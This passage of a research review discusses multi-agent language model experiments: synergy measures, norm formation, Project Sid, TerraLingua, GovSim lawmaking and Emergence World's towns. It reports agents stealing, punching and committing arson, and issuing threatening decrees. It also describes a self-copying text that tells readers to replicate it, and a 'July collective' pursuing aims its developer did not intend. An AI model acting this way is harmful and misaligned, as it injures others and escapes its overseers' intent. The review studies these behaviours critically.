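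If groups based on the filtered model still agreed, they would not need the scientific literature to do so. If agreement disappeared when partners could not respond, it would depend on interaction and not just on the agents' shared preferences. The filtering could never be perfect, since novels and news reports also often describe people picking up one another's habits.

### How to test whether a group is more than its members

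Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that researchers call a group's behaviour emergent only if it shows synergy, which is information about the outcome that is available only from several agents together. A group that has agreed on a name does not necessarily show synergy. Across games that end on different letters, any one agent's final choice reveals which letter won, and the other 23 agents' choices add no further information about it.

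To measure synergy, one first measures how much the agents' behaviour reveals about an outcome Y. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Write I(X₁; Y) for the information that agent 1 provides alone, and I(X₁, X₂; Y) for what both agents provide together. The decomposition divides this total into four parts, none of which can be negative:

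I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

Red is redundant information, which either agent can provide. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique to agent 1 and agent 2, and Syn is synergistic.

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the results differ. Engineers call this rule exclusive or (XOR).

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Off |
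| Heads | Tails | On |
| Tails | Heads | On |
| Tails | Tails | Off |

The lamp is on in half the cases, so learning its state provides 1 bit. Whether coin 1 lands heads or tails, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, depending on coin 2, so I(X₁; Y) = 0. Likewise, I(X₂; Y) = 0. Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are therefore all zero. Both coins together determine the lamp's state, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1, and the entire bit is synergy. If both agents could see the lamp, the entire bit would be redundant.

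Other cases are less clear because there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose how to measure one of the parts. Suppose the lamp lights only if both coins land heads. The two coins together provide 0.811 bits about the lamp, and each alone provides 0.311. A common method sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method counts as synergy only what one could reveal about the lamp without revealing anything about either coin on its own, which gives 0.311 bits. A claim that a group shows synergy should therefore hold under more than one method.

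The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents. Researchers can measure synergy pair by pair instead, or use a cruder score for the whole group:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V later)

V is some property of the whole group, such as its current error, and Xₖ is what agent *k* is doing. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. A negative score is inconclusive because the formula can count the same information more than once. If ten agents all provide the same 0.2 bits, the formula subtracts 2 bits instead of 0.2.

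### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a game that agents can rarely win by all doing the same thing. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses, do not know how many agents are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reason alike, they all guess the same number, so the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, the total jumps between 130 and 140. To hit the target, seven agents could guess 14 and three could guess 13.

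Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. He advised all agents to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. In the Plain condition, they received no other advice. In the Persona condition, each agent also had a character to play, for example a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin. In the ToM condition (short for "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think), agents had characters and were also told to consider what the others might guess.

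| | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error better than chance | No | No | Yes |
| Synergy remains after subtracting what simple binary search would produce | No | No | Yes |

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but each helped more when the other was high. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and members who contribute different things.

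The evidence for synergy depends heavily on how the analysis corrects for other causes. The last row of the table comes from an analysis that sorted guesses into three bands and compared the agents with simulated ones that did binary search and ignored everyone else. When Riedl used the same bands but removed only linear trends over time, Plain and Persona passed and ToM failed. On the group-wide score, about 3.5% of groups individually passed a test that 5% would pass by chance, although the pooled results were highly significant. In the ToM groups, adding a third agent to the most informative pair gave almost no further information about the group's next error. These groups were stable because pairs of agents moved in step, with no sign of a more complex division of labour.

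Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents also showed signs of synergy, but most groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed to find the target. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in a loop, reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess whenever they noticed they had reconsidered more than once.

The prompt in the ToM condition also included an instruction to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". The agents therefore divided roles most clearly when they had been instructed to complement each other, although the prompt did not specify who should guess high and who should guess low. Riedl did not set out to show that a group does better than a single agent, so the study cannot establish that the agents achieved something that one agent could not.

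### When the experimenter supplies the stakes

Flint Ashery's agents received points for matching, which raises a similar problem. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that experiments on norms usually build in the stakes that produce the norm. In the naming game, the experimenters decided that agents should want points and that only matching would earn them. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents in their cooperation experiment to maximise their resources. Simple programs also form conventions under such rewards. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form for reasons of their own.

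Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that do not depend on how the agents think:

1. **Regularity:** the agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. **Social maintenance:** the regularity disappears, at least at first, if agents can no longer reward or punish one another.
3. **Multiple equilibria:** when the experiment starts again under similar conditions, other groups can settle on something different.

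High-speed trading fails the third test. Firms push one another to trade faster, but every such market moves towards the highest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of result social scaffolding, because agents maintain it together but the structure of their situation determines it. The word agreed on in the 24-agent naming game counts as a norm under these tests. In groups large enough that the same word always wins, the result is social scaffolding, even though each agent still adjusts to its partners in the same way.

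Training seems to give language models some reason to conform. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models often gave up a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all chosen the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text and could not respond, so this was not yet a norm. Bito and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, and five of the six models they tested conformed more when others would see their vote or would keep working with them. The models behaved as if approval mattered to them, and in a real group other agents could give or withhold it.

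Anagnou and Salge suggest finding out which norms such tendencies produce by giving agents a situation without a score and comparing the result with a matched experiment that has one. Researchers should also compare models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model into an assistant. They should measure agents' actions rather than their statements, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again. Outside the laboratory, researchers with sufficiently complete logs of a group such as the July collective could restore an earlier state of the group, cut the channels through which its agents affected one another, and see whether its conventions survived.

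## Simulated worlds: roles, culture and inheritance

An agent in the naming game can only pick a name, so the game cannot show whether agents would divide up work, claim authority or pass on knowledge. Researchers study these questions in simulated worlds, where agents can move, gather resources and talk. The researchers can still rerun a simulation with one thing changed. But a richer world needs longer prompts and more software around each agent, and either can produce some of the observed behaviour.

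### Project Sid

The company Altera put groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) reported in *Project Sid* that the agents took up different jobs, changed a tax law by voting and spread a religion.

To study jobs, the researchers started 30 agents in one village with the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Within 20 minutes there were farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths, who behaved accordingly. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards made fences. When the researchers removed the software that let agents keep track of what others were doing, the agents chose similar roles and did not stick to them.

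The prompts explain much of this behaviour. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent received a summary of what the others were doing and was asked to choose a subgoal that served the village, keeping its current one unless it had already accomplished it. The agents' memories included the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which makes farming and mining obvious choices. The agents did settle among themselves who did which job.

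The tax experiment left less for the agents to decide. The researchers wrote a law that required 25 villagers to pay 20% of their belongings into a community chest. They also wrote the voting procedure and the prompts of three influencers, who campaigned for either higher or lower taxes. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the villagers cut the rate to between 5% and 10% and then paid 9% on average. The researchers had written in one anti-tax influencer's prompt that the rate should be "around 5-10%". The experiment does show that the law itself affected payments, because they stayed the same when the researchers ignored the villagers' feedback and left the law unchanged.

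The researchers made 20 of 500 agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion with a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and told them to convert others. They counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", even if it was declining to join. By this measure, the number of converts was still rising after two hours.

Nobody had planted the other trends in that simulation. Agents in the town of Woodhaven often talked about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. But these differences come from a single run, and the agents knew that Woodhaven was in a forest, which may have prompted the talk about ecology.

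Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents based on models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing. They also say that their agents lacked strong drives of their own, such as survival and curiosity.

### The rules of TerraLingua

In TerraLingua, a world built by researchers at the technology company Cognizant, agents must find food or starve. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) explains that the agents also know they will die and can leave texts for later agents.

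The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Its opposite edges join up, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. The controlled experiments started with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy and 100 timesteps to live. A timestep works like this:

1. Each agent sees the food, agents and texts within a short distance, along with messages from nearby agents. It also sees its remaining energy and lifetime, and a short note that it wrote to itself in the previous timestep.
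2. The agent chooses one action. It can move, give energy to a neighbour or take some, reproduce, or create, change, carry or destroy a text. It can also send a message to all agents in sight.
3. The program carries out the actions in random order. An agent that moves onto food eats it and gains energy.
4. Each agent loses one unit of energy and one timestep of life, and dies when either runs out.

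The researchers call the texts artifacts. Each has a name and lies on a square of the grid unless an agent picks it up. Any agent that steps on the square can read it. Its maker decides how long it lasts and can make it permanent.

An agent reproduced alone, by giving up energy, and its offspring received a randomly altered copy of its personality, a set of scores for traits such as openness, honesty and dominance. Agents could also inherit artifacts, which passed to whoever found them, related or not. All agents used the same fairly small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Because its weights never changed and the agents could not make working tools, they could modify only their notes, the shared texts and, by reproducing, the membership of the group.

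The standard prompt told agents that they had no set goal and could "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or do anything else they liked.

### What happens when agents cannot read one another's texts

The researchers ran the standard world five times, for up to 3,000 timesteps, and did the same with seven variations. A run ended early if all the agents died. To see whether agents built on earlier artifacts, the researchers had a language model trace which artifacts reused, changed or referred to which others. Five of the eight versions are in this table:

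| Version | Average length of run, in timesteps | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain of artifacts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, agents see only the current timestep | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| No remarks about goals in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Agents also see the previous 20 timesteps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
| Agents can create artifacts but not see existing ones | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

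In another version, which encouraged creativity, agents wrote almost ten artifacts each but neglected to eat or reproduce, and died out after 108 timesteps on average. The remaining two versions removed the personality traits and deducted 10 units of energy for each artifact.

When agents could not see artifacts, they built much shorter chains, even though these runs lasted longest. They also formed more groups of smaller size, divided up work less and took energy from one another more often. Agents can hardly extend a text they cannot see, so the shorter chains are partly a result of the experiment's design. The chain of 51 is still a useful baseline, because agents could hear about artifacts in messages or remember making them, and the model that traced the links may have found some that did not exist. Chains in the standard world were much longer.

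More surprisingly, the populations that could not read artifacts survived longest. The researchers suggest that these agents made decisions more easily because they had less information to process. If so, reading earlier texts hindered the other agents' survival more than it helped. A long chain of texts is not enough for cumulative culture, because it can grow without any agent learning anything useful.

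The researchers also conclude that a longer memory does not help culture develop, because runs became shorter and agents wrote less. But agents that could see the previous 20 timesteps built longer chains than those in the standard world, in less than half the time. The longer memory seems to have hurt their survival more than their ability to build on earlier texts. This result may not hold for other agents, since a stronger model might cope better with the extra information.

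### From greetings to decrees

The first artifacts in a run were mostly greetings and lists of food locations, and these remained the most common kind. Some agents soon wrote texts for others to use repeatedly. At timestep 30, one agent started a "collaboration wiki" with instructions for contributing and a list of contributors. At timestep 127, another divided the area into north, south, east and west zones to reduce crowding. Agents also wrote survival guides, and later versions combined advice from earlier ones.

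Claims to authority were rarer. Late in one run, an agent left an artifact ordering all agents to report to a particular square and threatening those who refused. Other agents answered with manifestos for free collaboration, and a later text contained a threat to destroy unauthorised collaborations. Such claims could also appear at the start of a run. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a run in which an agent claimed territory and demanded obedience in the first timestep, and two rivals made similar claims within five timesteps. By timestep 29, a "peace alliance" had written a founding charter. The factions overwrote one marker 31 times, and for about 70 timesteps the population did little feeding or reproducing.

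The agents' personalities may explain some of this. The dominance trait ranged from submissive to "assertive, controlling, leader-like", and the researchers added it partly because language models tend to be cooperative. A highly dominant agent that reads that it is free to compete or fight needs little social history to start issuing orders. Counting such orders in the runs without personality traits would show how much the trait contributed. The traits also shaped the division of labour. One guide suggested that agents high in openness explore unknown areas and that anxious agents look after safety, roles that follow almost directly from the trait labels.

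The best example of an institution is a community that shared energy under a text called CollaborationStrategy01. According to Cognizant AI Lab, this arrangement lasted more than 35 generations. When one agent began to spread misleading texts, others destroyed the texts, warned their neighbours and told them to follow the original strategy. Some also took energy from a disruptive member and announced that they were doing so to discourage disruption. Members were therefore enforcing a rule whose text could remain after its author died. To apply Anagnou and Salge's test of social maintenance, researchers could restart the community from the same point, with agents unable to take energy from each other, and see whether cooperation declined.

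Shared texts could also preserve mistakes. In another run, an agent left a note about possible unknown dangers. Others rewrote and repeated the warning until, by timestep 35, they were claiming that all food areas were fatal. Agents gave one another energy to support the campaign. The population starved, although there was no danger and plenty of food.

### Did novelty level off?

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each new artifact with all earlier ones in the same run. It rated the artifact's novelty from 0 (no new idea) to 5 (a completely new purpose or direction), and they averaged five ratings. "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 in the first timestep because there was nothing to compare it with, while a greeting with an offer to cooperate received a 1 one timestep later. Most artifacts scored 0. In the standard world, about 1 in 500 scored above 4.2, which the researchers counted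 as high, compared with about 1 in 800 when agents could not see artifacts.

To measure complexity, the researchers combined four properties of each text: its size after compression, how rare its words are on Wikipedia, how deeply its sentences nest clauses and phrases, and how surprising it is to GPT-2, an early language model. They calculated surprise as

S = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

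where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after reading those before it. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 1/2, S is about 0.7. If it gives every token a probability of 1/100, S is about 4.6. The combined score averaged 0.68 in the standard world and 0.60 when agents could not see artifacts.

Neither measure depends on whether a text is true or useful, so a false warning about food can score well on both if it is new and elaborate.

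Complexity kept rising or settled at a higher level when agents could reuse artifacts, and otherwise stayed flat or soon levelled off. The researchers' 500-token limit on each artifact may partly explain this. The published novelty figures pool all the artifacts from each version, so they don't show whether new ideas became rarer during a run. Long chains and complex texts do not establish the researchers' conclusion that TerraLingua supports open-ended cultural evolution. They did not run the prediction test that follows from Hughes and colleagues' definition.

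### Opening the world to the public

In July 2026 Cognizant let anyone add an agent to a shared version of TerraLingua and choose its name, personality and role. Cognizant AI Lab's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes much longer histories than those of the controlled runs. One family of agents, whose founder had a name but no personality instructions, wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. Another family set breeding quotas, and some of its members later wrote manifestos against them. One text, like Tierra's parasites, relied on others to copy it. It included an instruction for readers to copy it into each artifact they made, and it reached 587 artifacts by 128 agents.

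The lab itself planted a joke scripture with six commandments about how to rank well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but others copied and expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A group of 675 agents calling themselves Destroyers then deleted 98.6% of these texts. The surviving texts included a short code about telling the truth and respecting consent. The agents had transformed the scripture, although honesty and consent are also principles developers commonly teach language models.

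These stories are weaker evidence than the controlled runs. People had written some of the agents' personalities and some of the texts, and nobody ran a second copy of the world without them. The lab also selected the most striking episodes from a very large number of interactions. The poetry would be more informative if someone restarted the founder many times and counted how often its descendants became poets.

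### Are fixed sandboxes inadequate?

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that most simulations cannot capture the complexity of real societies, because their designers fix the tasks, limit how the world can change and decide in advance what to measure. In a society, people change their surroundings, and those changes affect how they live. A simulation with a fixed task mainly shows how well agents perform it. Researchers rarely model how coalitions form or institutions break down, and when they do, they usually allow only a narrow range of outcomes.

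Chen and colleagues want scenarios that keep changing in response to agents and outside events, agents and environments that reshape each other over long periods, and agents that can revise their own roles and ways of thinking. They regard unpredictability as a benefit.

TerraLingua is only partly self-modifying. Its agents have no assigned task and receive no score for their culture, and the texts they write change what later agents know. But its physical rules are as fixed as those of the Game of Life. No text can change where food grows or add to the actions agents can take. One agent created an "Energy Sharing Hub" and told readers to activate it to transfer 10 units of energy, but the hub existed only as text and could not transfer anything.

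Even so, agents in this fixed world formed coalitions, enforced norms and starved after convincing one another of a false alarm. This supports Chen and colleagues on fixed tasks, since a benchmark that scored agents on finding food would have recorded the false alarm only as a low score. It counts against the broader claim that anything like social complexity requires a world with changing rules. Fixed rules restrict what agents can invent, which is one reason to study other simulations, such as Emergence World, where agents make and change their own rules.

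Fixed rules also let the researchers compare worlds with and without readable artifacts while everything else stayed the same. If each world had rewritten its own physics, the researchers would have needed many more runs to tell whether a difference came from the artifacts or the new physics.

### From simulated worlds to real work

Cognizant AI Lab presents TerraLingua as a way for companies to learn how groups of agents might behave before deploying them. Simulations can help companies decide what to look for. They show, for instance, that a shared record can lead agents to keep believing something false, as happened with the imaginary contact list in the shared file system. But a company cannot use them to predict how often this will happen among its own agents.

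TerraLingua's agents had no job to do, and nobody outside their world checked what they did. A coding agent can test a false note about a program by running the program, but an agent that believes all food is deadly has a good reason not to try any. Working agents also have instructions, which may leave them little time to write manifestos. The choice of model matters too, as it did in the naming game.

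Researchers could repeat the most informative comparison with real tasks by giving several generations of coding agents the same series of projects and letting only some agents read earlier generations' notes. If the agents that could read the notes completed more projects, researchers could conclude that the notes contained useful knowledge. TerraLingua's survival figures give some reason to doubt that the notes would always help.

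### Which senses of "unspecified" apply?

Project Sid's instructions did not determine who took which job or which topics became popular in each town, but the religion and the direction of the tax vote came from prompts. Much of what TerraLingua's agents wrote was absent from their instructions, especially in the runs without remarks about goals. The agents' personality traits make this less clear for claims to authority.

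It is harder to tell whether training had rewarded these behaviours. Agents shared energy in every version of TerraLingua, and the researchers attribute this cooperation to developers training language models to be helpful. Cooperation among these agents is therefore weaker evidence of new behaviour than it would be among programs without such training.

The forms of the agents' culture came from human writing, which is full of wikis, charters, manifestos and farewell notes. One manifesto for freedom included a phrase in Chinese, which the model had learned in training. Interaction between the agents shaped the course of events, such as a vague warning growing into a ban on eating. No single agent had to plan the ban, since each could respond to the version of the warning it found.

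Neither project tested whether one agent could have achieved as much with the same resources. To test this for TerraLingua's survival guides, researchers could give a single agent as many turns as a whole population had and ask it to write the best guide it could. They could then place newcomers in identical worlds with either that guide or the population's, and compare how long they survived.

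## Experiments in which agents make and change their own rules

TerraLingua's agents could write any decree, but a decree could not change how their world worked. In other experiments, agents vote on rules, and software carries out at least some of their decisions. Most of this work started from a problem that agents make worse when each acts in its own interest.

### Why a group of agents might need rules

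*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents based on the same language model share a resource such as a fishing lake. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended it. In Rehm's version, the lake holds up to 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double in number, up to that limit. Each agent needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer has to make up the difference from its savings or drop out for good.

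When the lake is full, the agents can catch 10 fish each, because the 50 they leave will double to 100. If each catches 15 instead, the remaining 25 double to only 50. The agents can then catch a total of 25 a round without shrinking the stock further, but together they need 35. If they catch 35, the remaining 15 become 30, and in the next round even catching every fish would not feed everyone. To let the lake recover, they would have to live off their savings for a while.

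Each agent is better off if the others limit their catch and it does not. An agent that takes five fish too many from a full lake keeps all five, but the whole group starts the next round with 10 fewer fish.

In the original experiments, only the most powerful models of the time kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success. The agents may also have failed because they did not foresee the consequences of their catches. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that addresses this by telling each agent how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks. But an agent that knows the limit can still exceed it, so a group may also need rules.

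### Laws that take effect automatically

Rehm, who works at Meta, let the agents make laws. After fishing, they talk and may write a law as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings from one agent to another or remove a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows the agents its effects. If a majority votes for the law, the software applies it in every later round, so no agent can disobey.

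Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100 fish, 30 of the 40 groups that could legislate got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 that could not. After correction for six comparisons, this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the capacity gradually fell to 56, one of the 40 groups that could legislate got through without anyone starving, and none of the groups that could not legislate did.

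A full lake of 56 yields 28 fish a round, which feeds exactly four agents. A group could therefore save itself by removing one member early on, and the agents saw this option. In the standard version of the game, with one stable lake and two shrinking ones, about 17% of their 2,171 proposals would have removed agents whom the preview identified. Fewer than 2% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. With the lake shrinking to 56, 91 of 118 removal proposals would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the agent making the proposal, although removing one was enough.

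Agents' votes on removals varied so much with how the removal was presented that it is hard to infer a stable preference from them. Rehm took one removal law from an earlier game and put slightly different versions of it to a vote. When the preview showed which agent would be removed, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect yet, 55% were. Most voters in that case mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it. In another test, agents facing severe scarcity accepted their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest.

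Having money helped groups avoid the choice. Rehm gave 40 groups a treasury of 100 units each, which they could spend only by passing a law. Eleven of these groups survived the shrinking lake without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members.

### Five towns with the same constitution

The agents in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) could break their laws, as people can break most human laws. The paper describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for up to 15 days each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten characters with the same jobs, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could win by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved them. Agents could also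 receive credits from each other or steal them.

The constitution began with five articles and allowed amendments. A proposal at the town hall passed if 70% of all agents supported it, or seven out of ten, including the proposer. An administrator, a language model that was not a resident, then carried out the decision. It could add an article, register a new tool, or create or remove an agent. But nothing made agents follow the articles. The tools for punching, stealing and arson worked for any agent that was close enough, although their descriptions labelled these acts as criminal.

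The crime totals below cover punches, thefts and arson, and are from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary on Emergence AI's website. The other figures are from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
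| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | Some proposals, no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | Most activity of all, with much more dissent |

The agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day. They wrote the measures and decided to adopt them, but the prompts had suggested some of the subjects. An agent called Flora, whose job description called for an economy "where doing nothing is expensive", proposed a tax on inactive agents. Another measure required public claims to be testable, and the constitution already required evidence for any claim of progress.

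Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and the prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything. But the 98% approval rate may overstate how much the Claude agents agreed. A proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined the proposer, and the town averaged fewer than six recorded votes per proposal, so up to three agents may never have had to take a position.

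The prompts also made crime more likely. They listed punching as a way to gain influence, which every agent needed, while warning that violence was criminal. The job description of Anchor, the "conflict mediator", recommended physical confrontations. In the Grok town, Anchor was in a fistfight within hours. But all the towns received the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why one town had 683 crimes and another had none.

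### What one run per town can support

The models are the obvious explanation for that difference, but chance could also have contributed. Emergence AI ran each town several times and published figures from one run it considered representative. It reports that the overall pattern stayed the same between runs but the numbers varied, and it doesn't say by how much.

One run can show that an outcome is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often that outcome happens. A town with only a 20% chance of keeping all ten agents alive would still do so in about one run out of five. The ten agents don't count as ten separate trials either, because a single arsonist can affect all the others. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also chose models partly for their low cost, so each company's strongest model might have behaved differently.

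Even the counts are uncertain. The company's summary gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

To see what changed when the models were mixed, Akkil and colleagues calculated what share of each model's actions broke the rules:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
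| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole population, and that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its neighbours. For Claude, the evidence is three actions by one agent, Kade, which threatened an agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had already burned down Kade's home twice. Kade may have been retaliating rather than following norms it had learned, and the agents in the Claude town had no similar reason to retaliate.

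The fall in Grok's rate is much larger, but part of it may come from differences in the characters' jobs. All ten characters in the Grok town ran on Grok, including Anchor and Flora, who were among the first to commit violations. In the mixed town, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini, and only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist ran on Grok. A fairer test would compare the same character in both towns over many runs.

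Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed restraint, but in its summary the company gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

### Seven historical institutions as flowcharts

The towns shared one constitution but used different models. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) instead gave the same models different institutions, based on seven historical governments. Each institution is a flowchart that sets which agent acts at each stage and where the work goes next. The agents also received prompts describing their historical roles.

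Fei and colleagues tested three models on PinchBench, a set of 23 office tasks such as drafting emails, managing calendars and summarising data. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Institution | How it handled a task | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent did everything | 31 | 22 | 64 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 80 | 30 | 65 |
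| Soviet party-state | Chain of specialists | 62 | 9 | 63 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of specialists | 59 | 67 | 46 |
| Tang China | Reviewer could send plans back; six ministries then worked in parallel | 88 | 22 | 27 |
| US federal government | Five reviewers, each able to stop the task | 43 | 13 | 51 |
| Edo Japan | Coordinator split the task among four independent domains | 84 | 12 | 88 |
| Athens | Seven citizens voted on a proposal | 68 | 13 | 58 |

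Each model did best under a different institution. The Tang system did best with MiniMax and worst with Gemini. With Kimi, the Tang system's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved a plan. A review stage helps only if the agents can produce plans the reviewer will accept.

Fei and colleagues stress a gap of 57 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements for MiniMax, but the worst was the single agent, and the gap among the seven institutions was 45 points. The single MiniMax agent also used about 9,000 tokens per task, a tenth of what the Tang system used, so the comparison mixes the benefit of organisation with that of extra computation. The result for Edo Japan with Gemini is more convincing, because that system scored 24 points more than a single agent while using slightly fewer tokens.

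On ClaweBench, a harder set of 104 multi-step tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank to 8–12 points. The Qin-Han chain did best for MiniMax and Gemini, and the Soviet chain for Kimi. Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, institution and benchmark once, so some of these smaller differences may be noise.

The researchers wrote all seven institutions and kept them fixed during the experiments, so none evolved, despite the paper's title. They propose that future systems could switch institutions depending on the task, which would make sense if no single institution is best for every task.

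### Designing institutions before agents invent their own

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, October 2026) argues that any large population of agents will end up with some organisation, so people should design it in advance. Its example is the July collective, whose agents came up with vetoes and other conventions while pursuing aims that OpenAI had not intended. One case can't establish a general rule, and the agents in the GPT-5-mini town all died without casting a vote, even though they had a town hall, a constitution and an urgent common problem. But there were only ten of them, and the paper's claim is about large populations.

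Asaria and colleagues work at Transformer Lab, where they have built a society of AI researchers modelled on human science. A few hundred of the agents are principal investigators, who belong to labs and keep their identities and memories from one project to the next. They compete for computing power, which is the society's only scarce resource:

1. A human "mayor" issues a call for proposals, with a budget and a time limit, to a chosen set of labs.
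2. Each principal investigator in those labs decides whether to write a proposal or a document explaining why it declines.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers the method, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, and each successful investigator directs a group of roughly 100 agents.

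The mayor assigns no tasks. Asaria and colleagues think central planning works badly in research because nobody knows in advance which questions will lead to useful results. They also worry that agents left to themselves would duplicate work and copy one another. So the design includes "mavericks", who avoid what others have tried, "followers", who extend existing results, and "skeptics", who apply for grants to replicate or refute other labs' findings. Labs present their work at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which one is ahead.

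About 10,000 agents have worked in this society so far. The mayor asked them to improve the pretraining of language models, the main stage in which a model learns from text, but did not suggest a method. The labs settled on growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. One early paper left open whether to count the computation used to train the small model, and another found that the computation saved depended on how it was counted. A lab that had not been involved then proposed to rebuild the experiment with the small model's training included. It reported the same quality with about 30% less computation. Several other labs tested the claim independently, and they do not all agree.

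No one told the lab to investigate the accounting, so in that sense no one specified its question. But the mayor had chosen the overall subject and wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers. Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to know beforehand that accounting was the problem. They have not yet compared their society with a planner, or with unorganised agents, on the same budget. Without that comparison, the result can't be credited to the institutions, because thousands of agents with a lot of computing power might have found it anyway.

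### Voting on rules, obeying them and changing how they change

Agents have voted on rules, including rules they wrote themselves, and some of these votes had real effects. Emergence AI reports that the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. But a vote can also pass without changing anything, though reports about self-governing agents often treat a vote as evidence of government. In the mixed town, agents approved a plan to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the plan as implemented. Two agents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

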